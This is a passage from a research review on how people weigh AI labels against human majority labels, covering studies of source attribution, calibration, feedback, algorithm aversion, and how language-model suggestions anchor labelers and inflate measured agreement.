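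Sun and colleagues also tracked where people looked. People's eyes stopped more often on the description under the human description, and more often on the answer under the AI description. This suggests that people read an answer more carefully when they think a machine wrote it. The AI's name would be a useful warning if reviewers did the same with AI labels, but the Greek teachers corrected the algorithm's harsh mistakes less, even though they had good reason to look closely at its grade and a checklist beside it.

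Sun, Ma and other colleagues reported the same pattern a few months earlier, in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information* (2025). Their online survey of 142 people is a second piece of evidence. Their lab study also had 40 participants, eye tracking and a very similar design, so it may be the same experiment and shouldn't count as a third piece of evidence.

Replacing the human reviewer with a model wouldn't get rid of the bias. Sun and colleagues gave the same rating task to eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them rated the answers higher when they were described as coming from a human.

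### Difficulty, task and the kind of trust

Difficulty explains little of the conflict. In the photograph-counting experiments, it changed the algorithm's lead by less than 4 points. In the experiment with four tasks, people working unaided were right on about 73 percent of both the city photographs and the Reddit comments, yet attributing the advice to AI raised the activation rate for one and lowered it for the other. People also followed an AI's wrong advice on images they could have classified perfectly and on grades they could have worked out from a checklist, so deference to AI isn't limited to hard questions.

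The type of task explains more. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same procedure for all four tasks, and the preference reversed in the one task where most participants thought people would do better. Logg and colleagues found a preference for the algorithm even in predicting romantic attraction, so simply dividing tasks into objective and subjective doesn't explain the results. The preference seems to depend on who people think is good at the particular task. The Greek experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, since teachers doubted the algorithm's ability and still let its harsh grades stand. Humanities teachers, who might be expected to doubt it most, deferred to it at least as much as the others. Results for the same task also differed depending on the direction of the error.

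The results also conflict partly because the studies measured different kinds of trust. The health studies asked people how they felt about a text, and people favored the human name. Most of the experiments in which people favored the AI's name measured what they did with the advice. The Greek teachers are the best evidence for this explanation, because the same teachers rated the algorithm lower and followed it more. A reviewer can sincerely say that she trusts the labelers more than the AI and still be more lenient with the AI's mistakes.

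There are exceptions to the pattern of ratings favoring humans and behavior favoring AI. When judging sarcasm, people followed advice more if it carried a human name. In the experiment on airline passengers, people rated themselves more confident in the algorithm than in another participant. Behavior can also show no difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports on an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 points on average, and it made no difference whether the stated author was an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed what they read about the author.

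The wording of a question about trust probably matters as much as the choice between asking people and observing what they do. People's answers mostly matched their behavior when researchers asked which source would do better at the task, but matched it less well when the questions were about fairness, good intentions or general trustworthiness. Someone who wants to predict whether reviewers will follow an AI's labels on bank messages should ask them how many of those messages they think it labels correctly.

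The human adviser also varied between experiments: a professional in the health survey, a colleague in the grading experiment, and an anonymous participant or a crowd in many of the others. People might reasonably prefer an algorithm to a stranger and a doctor to an algorithm without having a general preference for humans or machines.

The majority label of three trained labelers falls somewhere between one person's judgment and the average of many, and it isn't clear that people would give it as much weight as it deserves. In the two experiments on estimating a man's body weight, people moved 30 percent of the way toward the average of many past participants and 35 percent of the way toward the guess of just one. One experiment recruited from an online marketplace and the other from a university, so the comparison is loose. But an average of many guesses is normally much more accurate than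 a single guess, and there is no sign in these figures that people took that into account.

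## How perceived reliability and predictability change reliance

People often have an opinion of a source before they see any of its work, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found that such opinions affect how often they use its advice. A reviewer who works through hundreds of disputed items can also learn from experience how often each source is right and which messages it tends to get wrong. Most experiments on this kind of learning showed people an AI's answers with no majority label beside them, so they are indirect evidence about disputes.

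### Usually right, or wrong in recognizable ways

A source is reliable if it is usually right. It is predictable if a person can tell, before knowing the answer, when it will be wrong.

Suppose an AI and the majority of human labelers disagree on 100 messages, each with two possible labels, so one of them is always right. The AI is right on 60. If its 40 mistakes are scattered among messages that look like all the others, a reviewer who can't work out the labels herself does best by always choosing the AI's label, which gets 60 right. But if the AI is wrong on exactly the 40 messages that mention a foreign currency, she can follow the labelers on those and the AI on the rest, and get all 100 right. The AI is equally reliable in both cases, but a reviewer who knows only that it is right 60 percent of the time can't use this pattern.

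A predictable source can be more useful than a more reliable one. If the AI were right on only 30 messages, but all 70 mistakes were on one recognizable kind, she could get all 100 right. She would get only 90 right with an AI that was right on 90 and made scattered mistakes. But the kind has to be easy to recognize. If she mistakes one message in ten of each kind for the other, her score in the foreign-currency case falls to 54 + 36 = 90.

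*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a person's mental model of an AI as a function, m: x → {T, F}, that records whether the person trusts the AI to get each input x right. Trust can therefore vary from one input to the next, whereas a belief about reliability is a single number.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports an experiment with AIs designed to fail in particular situations, although the task was a strategy game rather than labeling. One AI, for example, stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. People who understood the fault were better at choosing when to use the AI, and they could also prevent the fault by luring the enemy out of that corner. They may already have been better players, however. The paper suggests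 that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one whose behavior is hard to follow.

But people may not pick up such patterns easily. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) collected people's expectations of themselves, other people and AI agents. People tended to overestimate the AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't. A reviewer who has watched an AI do well on transfers might therefore trust it on cards too, even after it has made several mistakes on them.

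### When people see the right answers

People can become very good at using an AI if they learn the correct answer after each item. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 Mechanical Turk workers to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each worker had help from one of three image classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Workers saw the classifier's answer from the start for 192 of the photographs and did not see it for the other 64. After every photograph, they saw the correct category.

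People did better with the AI than without it in all three groups, including the one whose classifier was worse than they were. They also came close to an upper limit that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues calculated by counting a photograph as correctly classified if either the person or the classifier would have got it right. Reaching that limit reliably would require always knowing which of the two was right.

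The participants must have had some idea of when to use the classifier, because knowing its overall accuracy couldn't have produced this result. Someone who knew only that the classifier was less accurate than she was should have ignored it, and would have gained nothing. Participants could draw on several aids, including the feedback, a colored display of the classifier's confidence, and their lifelong experience of recognizing objects such as bears and bicycles. Having to rate their own confidence in each answer may also have made them think harder. Every group received feedback, so we can't tell how much it contributed to their success.

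*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found initial signs that people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice according to its accuracy within a few rounds. This is encouraging about reliability, but a person can learn that a model is often wrong without learning to predict when it will be wrong.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that feedback didn't teach people to tell when a model would be wrong. Their 72 participants predicted whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. They then chose between their own prediction and that of a model trained on the same kind of data. Half saw the model's prediction before choosing, and half didn't. Everyone practiced on 20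 cases and then decided 40 more, with feedback after each.

The researchers chose some cases where the model was nearly certain and others where it was little better than a coin toss. People who didn't see the model's confidence chose its prediction about equally often in both kinds of cases. After dozens of rounds of feedback, their choices still showed no clear sign that they could tell the two kinds apart.

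### Telling people when the AI is unsure

Other participants in the same experiment saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. They chose the model's prediction more often when that number was high, even when they had to hand over the case without seeing the prediction. The difference was clear once the model's confidence rose above 80 percent. So a confidence score can help people predict when the model will be right, which they don't work out for themselves.

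It didn't make their final answers more accurate, however. The participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own and the model 75 percent. The model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence, so using their own answer when the score was low didn't help. In general, knowing that a source is likely to be wrong helps only if there is a better alternative. On disputed items with two possible labels, an AI that is right only 55 percent of the time is still more reliable than the majority, which is right 45 percent of the time.

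Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that the model did not use marital status, the most important of the eight facts. This made no significant difference to how often people chose the model's prediction. They were probably right not to rely on it less, because the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83 percent against 84 on a representative sample). A reviewer may likewise know that the AI lacks information she has, such as a customer's earlier messages, but not know which of its labels are wrong as a result.

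Explanations didn't have the same effect as confidence scores. In a second experiment, people saw a chart of how much each fact had pushed the model toward its prediction. The researchers expected people to be more cautious when the chart showed no strong reasons, but people chose the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Only nine people took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

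The scores worked as a guide partly because the model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right. Casanova and colleagues tested language models whose stated confidence would be a worse guide, because it barely changed with the definition the models were given.

### Judging a source without knowing who was right

Reviewers seldom get the feedback that people had in these experiments, because a label wouldn't need review if somebody already knew the right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that people usually ask language models about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. It predicts that people's reliance will follow accuracy less closely without feedback.

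One thing a person can still observe is how often the source agrees with her. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) uses this to model how people judge advisers when nobody tells them the answers. For a question with two possible answers, if the person and the adviser make independent errors, the rate at which they agree is

agreement = (her accuracy × the adviser's accuracy) + (her error rate × the adviser's error rate)

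The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong. A more accurate adviser agrees with her more often, as long as she is right more than half the time, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy. The paper's model assumes that people treat every agreement as proof that the adviser was right. The table shows what such a person would conclude about two sources.

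| Her own accuracy | Agrees with a source that is right 90% of the time | Agrees with a source that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A person who is right 80 percent of the time can tell the two sources apart, but would estimate that the better one is right only 74 percent of the time. A person who is right 60 percent of the time can barely tell them apart. This method is therefore least helpful to people with the weakest judgment, who would benefit most from finding a good source.

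Shared mistakes mislead her, as they do the statistical methods described earlier, because she will count them in the AI's favor. When she settles a dispute between two labels, she sides with one source over the other. If she starts with a slight preference for the AI and lets that preference decide the close calls, her own decisions will seem to show that the labelers are often wrong.

### A better model and no better labels

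The experiment by Desmond and colleagues shows what can happen when the AI improves. People sorted a phone company's messages into 21 topics. After a training round with feedback, they labeled 79 messages without feedback. Both versions of the classifier ranked topics by probability, and the table shows how often people chose the top-ranked topic.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
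| Top suggestion was right | 44% | 59% |
| People chose the top suggestion | 45% | 64% |
| Chose it when it was right | 88% | 90% |
| Chose it when it was wrong | 11% | 26% |
| Final label was right | 79% | 78% |

(The third row is calculated from the others.) People chose the weaker classifier's suggestion 45 percent of the time and the stronger one's 64 percent of the time. Much of this 19-point difference would have appeared even if people had ignored the classifiers, so the close match with the classifiers' accuracies (44 and 59 percent) is weaker evidence of good calibration than it first appears. People working unaided were right on 72 percent of messages. If they were equally likely to be right on every message, they would have matched the weaker classifier's correct suggestions on 0.72 × 44 = 32 percent of messages and the stronger one's on 42 percent, which leaves only about half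 of the difference to explain in some other way.

People given better suggestions didn't produce better labels, because they followed wrong suggestions more often. When the top suggestion was wrong, people using the weaker classifier still found the right topic about 72 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for people using the stronger one. If people using the stronger classifier had matched that 72 percent, their overall accuracy would have been 82 or 83 percent instead of 78.

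Desmond and colleagues offer a possible reason. The weaker classifier often displayed high confidence in a wrong topic, which may have made people suspicious of it. The stronger one spread its confidence more evenly across topics and was right more often, so people may have checked its labels less.

It's also possible that people treated both classifiers the same way. Extra training probably fixed the easiest mistakes first, so the messages that the stronger classifier still got wrong would have been harder for people too, and its wrong suggestions more tempting. With groups this small, the difference in their choices could also be due to chance. When asked afterward, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how accurate they thought the suggestions were.

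### Three wrong labels at the start

Beck and colleagues tested directly whether early experience changes how people treat an AI. In 2025, their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each saw a table from a report and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", then marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The scope is the category of a company's emissions that the figure covers. The researchers had written the AI's answers.

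Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong.

People who had begun with three wrong figures accepted wrong figures and rejected right ones at about the same rates as everyone else. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have had opinions of AI too firm for three examples to change, or that they may have checked each figure afresh. Checking afresh would be good, because each figure should be judged against its own table.

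A less flattering explanation is that people may not have noticed that the first three figures were wrong. The researchers describe no feedback, so anyone who missed the mistakes had learned nothing bad about the AI. Many of the mistakes were easy to miss, and people spent about the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 seconds and 55), which doesn't suggest that they hesitated over the wrong ones. Three items is also a small sample, and a reviewer who sees the AI make the same mistake every day for a month may react quite differently.

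### Mistakes that people can see

How often people caught a wrong figure depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82 percent of misspelled values, such as a number with two digits swapped, and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, which belonged to another year or scope. But they caught only 31 percent of the mistakes that could be spotted only by understanding the rules about which figures count. Recognizing that another figure was correct took specialist knowledge of how companies report the emissions from their electricity, and only 21 percent of people judged it correctly. Each participant saw at most seven wrong figures, so these percentages are based on very few tables.

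People notice some kinds of mistakes more often than others, which makes it hard for them to learn where an AI is weak. Suppose an AI makes 50 misspellings and 50 mistakes about the rules, and a reviewer catches 41 of the misspellings but only about 16 of the rule mistakes. She will conclude that the AI is mainly bad at spelling, check the spelling most closely, and trust the AI most on the rules, where most of its undetected mistakes are. In a labeling project, the labelers' votes could correct this impression if the labelers knew the rules better than she did.

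Obvious mistakes can also make people distrust an AI on tasks it does well. In earlier experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid made mistakes on easy searches trusted it less and disagreed with it more on hard searches than those whose aid failed only on hard ones, and they did worse overall as a result. People apparently reason that an aid that misses an obvious target must be bad at finding hidden ones. That is often true of people, but an AI may be bad at something easy and still be good at something hard. A reviewer who sees an AI obviously mislabel a one-word message could wrongly stop trusting its labels on long messages.

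### What seeing mistakes does to the choice between a model and a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how seeing a statistical model make mistakes affects people's willingness to rely on it. In most of their five studies, people chose between the model's forecasts and their own. In one, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, which is closer to a reviewer's position. The task was to forecast business students' performance in their program, as a percentile among their classmates, from facts such as test scores and work experience.

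Some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, some saw 15 of the other participant's, some saw both, and some saw neither. They all then chose whose forecasts for ten more students would determine their pay, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The table shows people's average estimate of how often each source would be that close.

| What people had seen | Expected of the model | Expected of the other participant |
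|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53% | 45% |
| The participant's forecasts | 51% | 37% |
| The model's forecasts | 38% | 41% |
| Both | 43% | 40% |
| How often each was that close | 18% | 14% |

(The last row is calculated from the average pay each source would have earned.) People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had also seen the human forecaster do worse. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistakes.

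The table also supports a more favorable reading, in which people began far too optimistic about both sources and seeing the forecasts made their beliefs more accurate. Because they had expected more of the model, their opinion of it fell further, by 15 points among those who saw only the model's forecasts, compared with 8 points for the participant among those who saw only the participant's. But their choices got worse even as their beliefs about the model became more accurate, because the model was still the better forecaster.

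Part of the reason is that, across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People usually chose the model only when they had more confidence in it, and seeing its mistakes was often enough to remove that difference. A reviewer who breaks ties the same way will side with the labelers whenever she thinks the two sources are about equally good. She could think that quite often on disputed items, where an AI that is 90 percent accurate overall may be right only half the time.

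Participants also had to choose one source for all ten students, so they couldn't have used the model selectively even if they had learned where it went wrong. The experiment shows how visible mistakes affect beliefs about reliability, but it doesn't test predictability. A reviewer who can choose again for every message has less reason to abandon a source because it makes mistakes on one kind of message.

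Other experiments also suggest that mistakes strongly affect trust. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise an automated system with an aid that identified faults, and found that the aid's failures changed trust more than its correct recommendations did. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave feedback to a simulated image model gave lower estimates of its accuracy than people who only reviewed its output, after controlling for its actual accuracy. The effect was small, but it may matter for reviewers, many of whom correct an AI all day.

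### Attitudes and effort

People's general opinion of AI may matter more than what they see of a particular system. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants about AI and automation a week before the task. Participants with more favorable views accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate, while those with less favorable views caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct figures.

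Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants took that survey. The views of the rest are unknown, but they behaved much like the people most favorable to AI. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random. Their models adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but people skeptical of AI may differ in other ways that make them better at reading tables.

The advantage of skepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven figures used to score people were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have been right more often than someone who accepted everything. Suppose a skeptic rejects 30 percent of correct labels and accepts 30 percent of wrong ones, while an enthusiast rejects 20 percent of correct labels and accepts 40 percent of wrong ones. With three correct labels and four wrong ones, the skeptic makes slightly fewer mistakes, 2.1 against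 2.2. With 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, the skeptic makes 30 mistakes and the enthusiast 22. An AI is wrong much more often on disputed items than on ordinary ones, so the skeptic might still do well as a reviewer, but someone would have to check this for each AI.

Reliance also increased when disagreeing took more work. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. They marked fewer figures as incorrect than the others did, so they missed more mistakes but also rejected fewer correct figures. In the simple comparison, they were slightly more accurate (68 percent against 66), a statistically significant difference, but accuracy didn't change in the models that adjusted for people's characteristics. The extra work did cause over-reliance, as Beck and colleagues say, but neither analysis shows that it reduced overall accuracy. A bonus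 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference to any of these measures.

The extra work changed how often people followed the AI, even though the AI itself was the same. In a review, choosing either of the two labels on screen usually takes one click, while writing in a third takes more effort. When both labels are wrong, reviewers may therefore accept one without much trust in either source.

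### Predicting the labelers

There is much less evidence on whether people can predict other people's labeling mistakes. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people expected the other participant to be better than the model at noticing exceptions and learning from mistakes, and the model to be better at weighing information consistently. These were only expectations, but they may help explain why people forgive human mistakes more easily. If someone expects a person to learn, a mistake is a poor guide to what that person will do next, while a model's mistake looks likely to happen again.

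Reviewers can work around a mistake more easily when it follows a pattern. If a classifier always confuses refunds with chargebacks, a reviewer can learn to follow the labelers on those messages. A tired labeler's mistakes have no such pattern, and a different group of three people may label each message. Labelers who have all misunderstood an instruction are more predictable, because they will mislabel the same kind of message until someone corrects them.

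A split vote among labelers can also serve as a warning, since a split majority is usually wrong more often than a unanimous one. A reviewer can use this without knowing anything about the labelers, though she may need to see how often split and unanimous votes are right.

What a reviewer learns about when to trust an AI can go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* is mainly about this problem, which arises when engineers update an AI that people have got used to. Suppose 40 of every 100 disputed messages mention a foreign currency, and the reviewer gets all 100 right by following the labelers on those 40 and the AI on the other 60. An update then makes the AI right on all 40 but wrong on 30 of the other 60, so its score rises from 60 to 70. If the reviewer keeps her old rule, she gets all 40 foreign-currency messages and 30 of the others wrong, so her score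 drops from 100 to 30.

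## Language-model suggestions where no single label is right

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers could mark each answer as right or wrong because they knew the student's percentile or the number of people in the photograph. In some labeling tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a speaker sounds hopeful, the answer depends partly on the reader, and several labels may be defensible.

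The main evidence on AI suggestions in these tasks comes from labelers who saw an AI label while choosing their own, not from reviewers choosing between an AI label and a majority label. The evidence still matters for review, because the suggestions labelers see affect how much reviewers can rely on the resulting majority label.

### What calibration means without a right answer

Suppose 60 percent of qualified people would call a comment toxic, and a model labels it toxic with 95 percent confidence. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is right and its confidence looks slightly low. But a qualified person picked at random has only a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the model, so by that measure its confidence is 35 points too high.

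Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the majority label is the wrong standard for a model's confidence when people inherently disagree. They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of people's answers on each item. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps a conventional calibration measure but computes it against a label drawn at random from people's answers. It also uses scores that penalize any departure from the full spread. One of these, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person drawn says "toxic" and 0 if not. On this comment, which 60 percent of people call toxic, a stated probability of 95 percent scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36. A stated probability of 60 percent scores 0.24, which is the lowest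 and therefore best score possible.

Both papers are about models' confidence rather than people's trust, but the same idea can apply to a reviewer. We can ask her how many of 100 qualified people would choose the AI's label for such a comment, instead of how often the AI is right. Her answer is calibrated if it matches the real share. Someone has to decide who counts as qualified, though, and different groups may give different shares.

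A small panel also estimates that share poorly. A majority of three labelers drawn from the people in this example would choose "not toxic" about 35 percent of the time, so a dispute between the AI and the majority might disappear if three other people had labeled the comment.

The bank customer's ambiguous message about a missing transfer did have one right topic, even if no labeler could tell which, because the customer knew whose account the money was going to. More information would have settled that dispute, but it may not settle a dispute about toxicity.

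### An experiment with conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment on how a language model's suggestions change labels of this kind. In it, 410 crowdworkers labeled quotes from recorded group conversations more than 7,000 times in all. (In the abstract of the published version, Schroeder and colleagues give the number of workers as 350.)

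Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from conversations in New York in 2022 about Covid-19 and vaccination. A community partner helped write a list of 20 labels, many of them reasons for a health decision, such as "Family & Friends" or "Basing decisions on data". Labelers selected every label that applied to a quote, or none. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

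Many of these choices are debatable. One speaker praised a place with activities for children, adding, "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." The model suggested the label "Employers", which was meant for workplaces that influence people's health decisions. The quote doesn't mention health, so a labeler could reasonably reject the suggestion. But the conversation was about health, so another labeler might accept it.

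There were four main groups:

- The first saw no suggestions.
- The second saw GPT-4's suggestions below the quote, headed "Suggested tags".
- The third saw the same suggestions headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- The fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted among the answer options.

Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with no source named. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the first two conditions with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston and a list of 41 labels.

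### How many suggestions people took

For the New York quotes, the table shows the average share of a model's suggested labels that labelers also chose. The first row compares the labels chosen by people who saw no suggestions with the labels GPT-4 would have suggested.

| What labelers saw | At least 3 of 5 chose it | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 24% | 8% |
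| GPT-4's suggestions, in any of the three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama's suggestions | 65% | 53% | 30% |

Naming the AI made little difference. At the usual threshold of three votes, uptake varied by at most 6 points across all three formats, including the one with the words "from AI", while showing suggestions at all raised it by more than 40 points. People also rated the suggestions about equally helpful in every format. Highlighting had a more visible effect on unanimity, with all five labelers choosing 38 percent of the highlighted suggestions.

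This is weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than the experiments that attributed the same advice to an AI and to a human. No participants in this experiment were told that the suggestions came from people, and those who saw no source may have guessed that a program wrote them.

Suggestions may not be safe to show even if people reject a fair number of them. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups of labelers accepted between 68 and 73 percent of a trained model's suggestions in each of two rounds, and the researchers concluded that the labelers remained critical. But a majority vote can magnify a modest influence on each person, because a suggestion pushes everyone in the same direction and voting cancels out only mistakes that differ from person to person. If five people each accept a suggestion with a probability of 70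 percent, independently of each other, at least three accept it 84 percent of the time. If each would have chosen that label 45 percent of the time without the suggestion, at least three would have chosen it only 41 percent of the time. A 25-point change in each person's probability of choosing the label becomes a 43-point change in the majority's.

### Surer, but no faster

People who saw suggestions spent longer on each New York quote, between 66 and 91 seconds depending on the group, compared with 54 seconds for people working unaided. Some of the extra time may have gone to an added question asking them to rate the suggestions.

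In all the New York groups with suggestions, people reported more confidence in their answers, a better understanding of the task, a better understanding of the community whose conversations they had labeled, and a greater ability to explain its concerns. The differences were small to medium. In the Boston groups, three of these four ratings rose.

Schroeder and colleagues also included questions to check that people understood the task. People failed about 12 percent of them, with no significant difference between groups. That rules out the worst carelessness, but the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone in a pilot test agreed on the answers. The results therefore can't show whether people relied too much on suggestions about debatable quotes, where over-reliance would be hardest to notice.

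### Different labels, better grades for the model

The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the data. Without them, a majority of labelers applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations. When labelers saw GPT-4's suggestions with no source named, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department might conclude from the first set of labels that statistics hardly mattered to these residents, but decide from the second to start giving them charts.

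The suggestions also raised the models' measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. A label counted as correct if at least three of five people had chosen it.

| | F1 against people who saw no suggestions | F1 against people who saw that model's suggestions |
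|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average of 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama, average of 20 labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, "Health Education & Support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, "Discussion of post-pandemic future" | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so the higher scores came entirely from the change in the standard used to score them. GPT-4's score rose most on one of the two labels where it had agreed least with the unaided labelers, and did not rise on the label where it had agreed with them most.

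The new standard may have been better. Someone reading a long quote with 20 boxes to tick will overlook some labels that apply, and a suggestion may remind her of them. But the models may also have interpreted some labels differently from people, as Casanova and colleagues found with toxicity. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided labelers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have interpreted "Health Education & Support" differently from people, in which case its suggestions would have led the labelers to adopt that meaning. The experiment had no expert labels to help separate these explanations, and experts might not have agreed either.

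The labelers were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject. Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts, or people with ties to the community, might be more willing to reject a suggestion.

### When agreement stops being evidence

When labelers haven't seen the AI label, their agreement with it is evidence that it is right, because they could easily have chosen something else. If they have seen it, they may agree because it influenced them, so their consensus is no longer independent evidence, even though the votes look the same to the reviewer.

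An example with clear right answers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 items with two possible labels. Labelers working alone reach the AI's answer on 80 percent of the items it gets right and 10 percent of those it gets wrong. If they see the AI label first, these figures rise to 95 and 70 percent. (All of these numbers are made up.)

| | Labelers work alone | Labelers see the AI label first |
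|---|---|---|
| AI label and majority label agree | 52 | 85 |
| AI's chance of being right when they agree | 92% | 67% |
| Disputed items | 48 | 15 |
| AI mistakes that cause no dispute | 4 | 28 |

A reviewer who knows only that the AI is right 60 percent of the time learns a lot from agreement in the first column and very little in the second. In the second column she also has far fewer disputes to settle, but she never sees 28 of the AI's 40 mistakes because they cause no dispute.

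Real projects can produce the same appearance of progress. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), people and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether chatbots' replies showed social bias. In one conversation, a user kept returning to the idea that children shouldn't be born, and the chatbot explained why having them is a personal decision. Most labelers called that reply biased, but the model didn't. When people first worked alone, their majority label matched the model's on 79 percent of items. They then returned to the items where they had differed from the model, saw its label and reasons, and judged whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97 percent.

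That second figure could hardly have fallen, because people reconsidered only the labels on which they had disagreed with the model. Accepting a label is also easier than choosing one. The researchers present the second round only as a way to understand ambiguous cases, and warn against treating it as an independent measure of agreement. Someone who saw the 97 percent without that warning could easily conclude that the model was almost as good as the labelers.

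Agreement among the labelers has the same problem. It rose from 74 to 83 percent in *DyMT-ESB*, and projects often report such figures as evidence of quality. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes the problem in an older task, marking the grammatical structure of sentences. Research from 1993 had found that people agreed more when they corrected a program's output than when they started from scratch. In the 2016 experiment, the labels that began with a program's output were worse than those people had made from scratch and then reviewed. More agreement can therefore come with worse labels, even in a task with fairly strict rules.

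Hiding the AI label from labelers, at least until they have given a first answer, keeps their votes separate from it only if they don't consult a model themselves. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that crowdworkers often consult one.

### The case against consensus

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that unaided consensus was already a poor standard, though the discussion so far assumes it was worth protecting. They reviewed 346 papers about data labeling from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and conclude that projects often treat real differences between people as errors to remove.

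Munir and colleagues object to majority votes mainly because they favor whichever group supplies the most labelers. For example, people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, so a panel with few members of that group will tend to miss it. They also cite an experiment in which changing the makeup of a jury changed 14 percent of decisions about whether content was toxic. The items that reach a reviewer are probably more like that 14 percent than the rest.

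Another objection is that human labelers aren't fully independent even without an AI. Workers who risk losing their pay may guess what the client wants and suppress their own view. If five of them make the same guess, their agreement will reflect the client's expectations more than the item's content.

These are good reasons not to treat a majority label as the truth, but the review can't show how often majorities are wrong, because it groups papers by theme and doesn't combine their results into an error rate. The search probably also brought in many critics of consensus, because its terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivis*" alongside neutral ones such as "ground truth". The argument is strongest for subjects like toxicity and safety, and much weaker for a bank message with a definite meaning that two tired labelers missed.

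The criticism doesn't make the AI label a better choice either. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) notes that a language model also combines the views in a great deal of human writing, and may underrepresent minorities as a majority vote does. If labelers see the model's suggestions, those with unusual views may shift toward its answer before anyone has recorded their own. Munir and colleagues also object to showing labelers these suggestions, because people who check a model's output tend to confirm anything plausible.

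### Someone still has to decide

Researchers can keep the full range of answers when they train a model or describe what a community thinks. But many uses of labels, such as deciding whether to remove a comment from a website, require a single answer, so a project still needs a rule for choosing one.

The alternatives that Munir and colleagues discuss also require choosing whose judgment counts. Using a jury with a particular makeup means deciding who belongs on it and how to turn its members' answers into a result. Letting experts from the affected community overrule a model's labels gives those experts the final decision. Either approach may be fairer than a simple majority.

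A project also needs human answers to check its AI against. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) compared GPT-4's labels with human ones and found that GPT-4's were generally good but varied a lot in quality between tasks, even within the same dataset. Finding the tasks where GPT-4 did worse required human labels, and labels that GPT-4 had influenced would have hidden some of those tasks.

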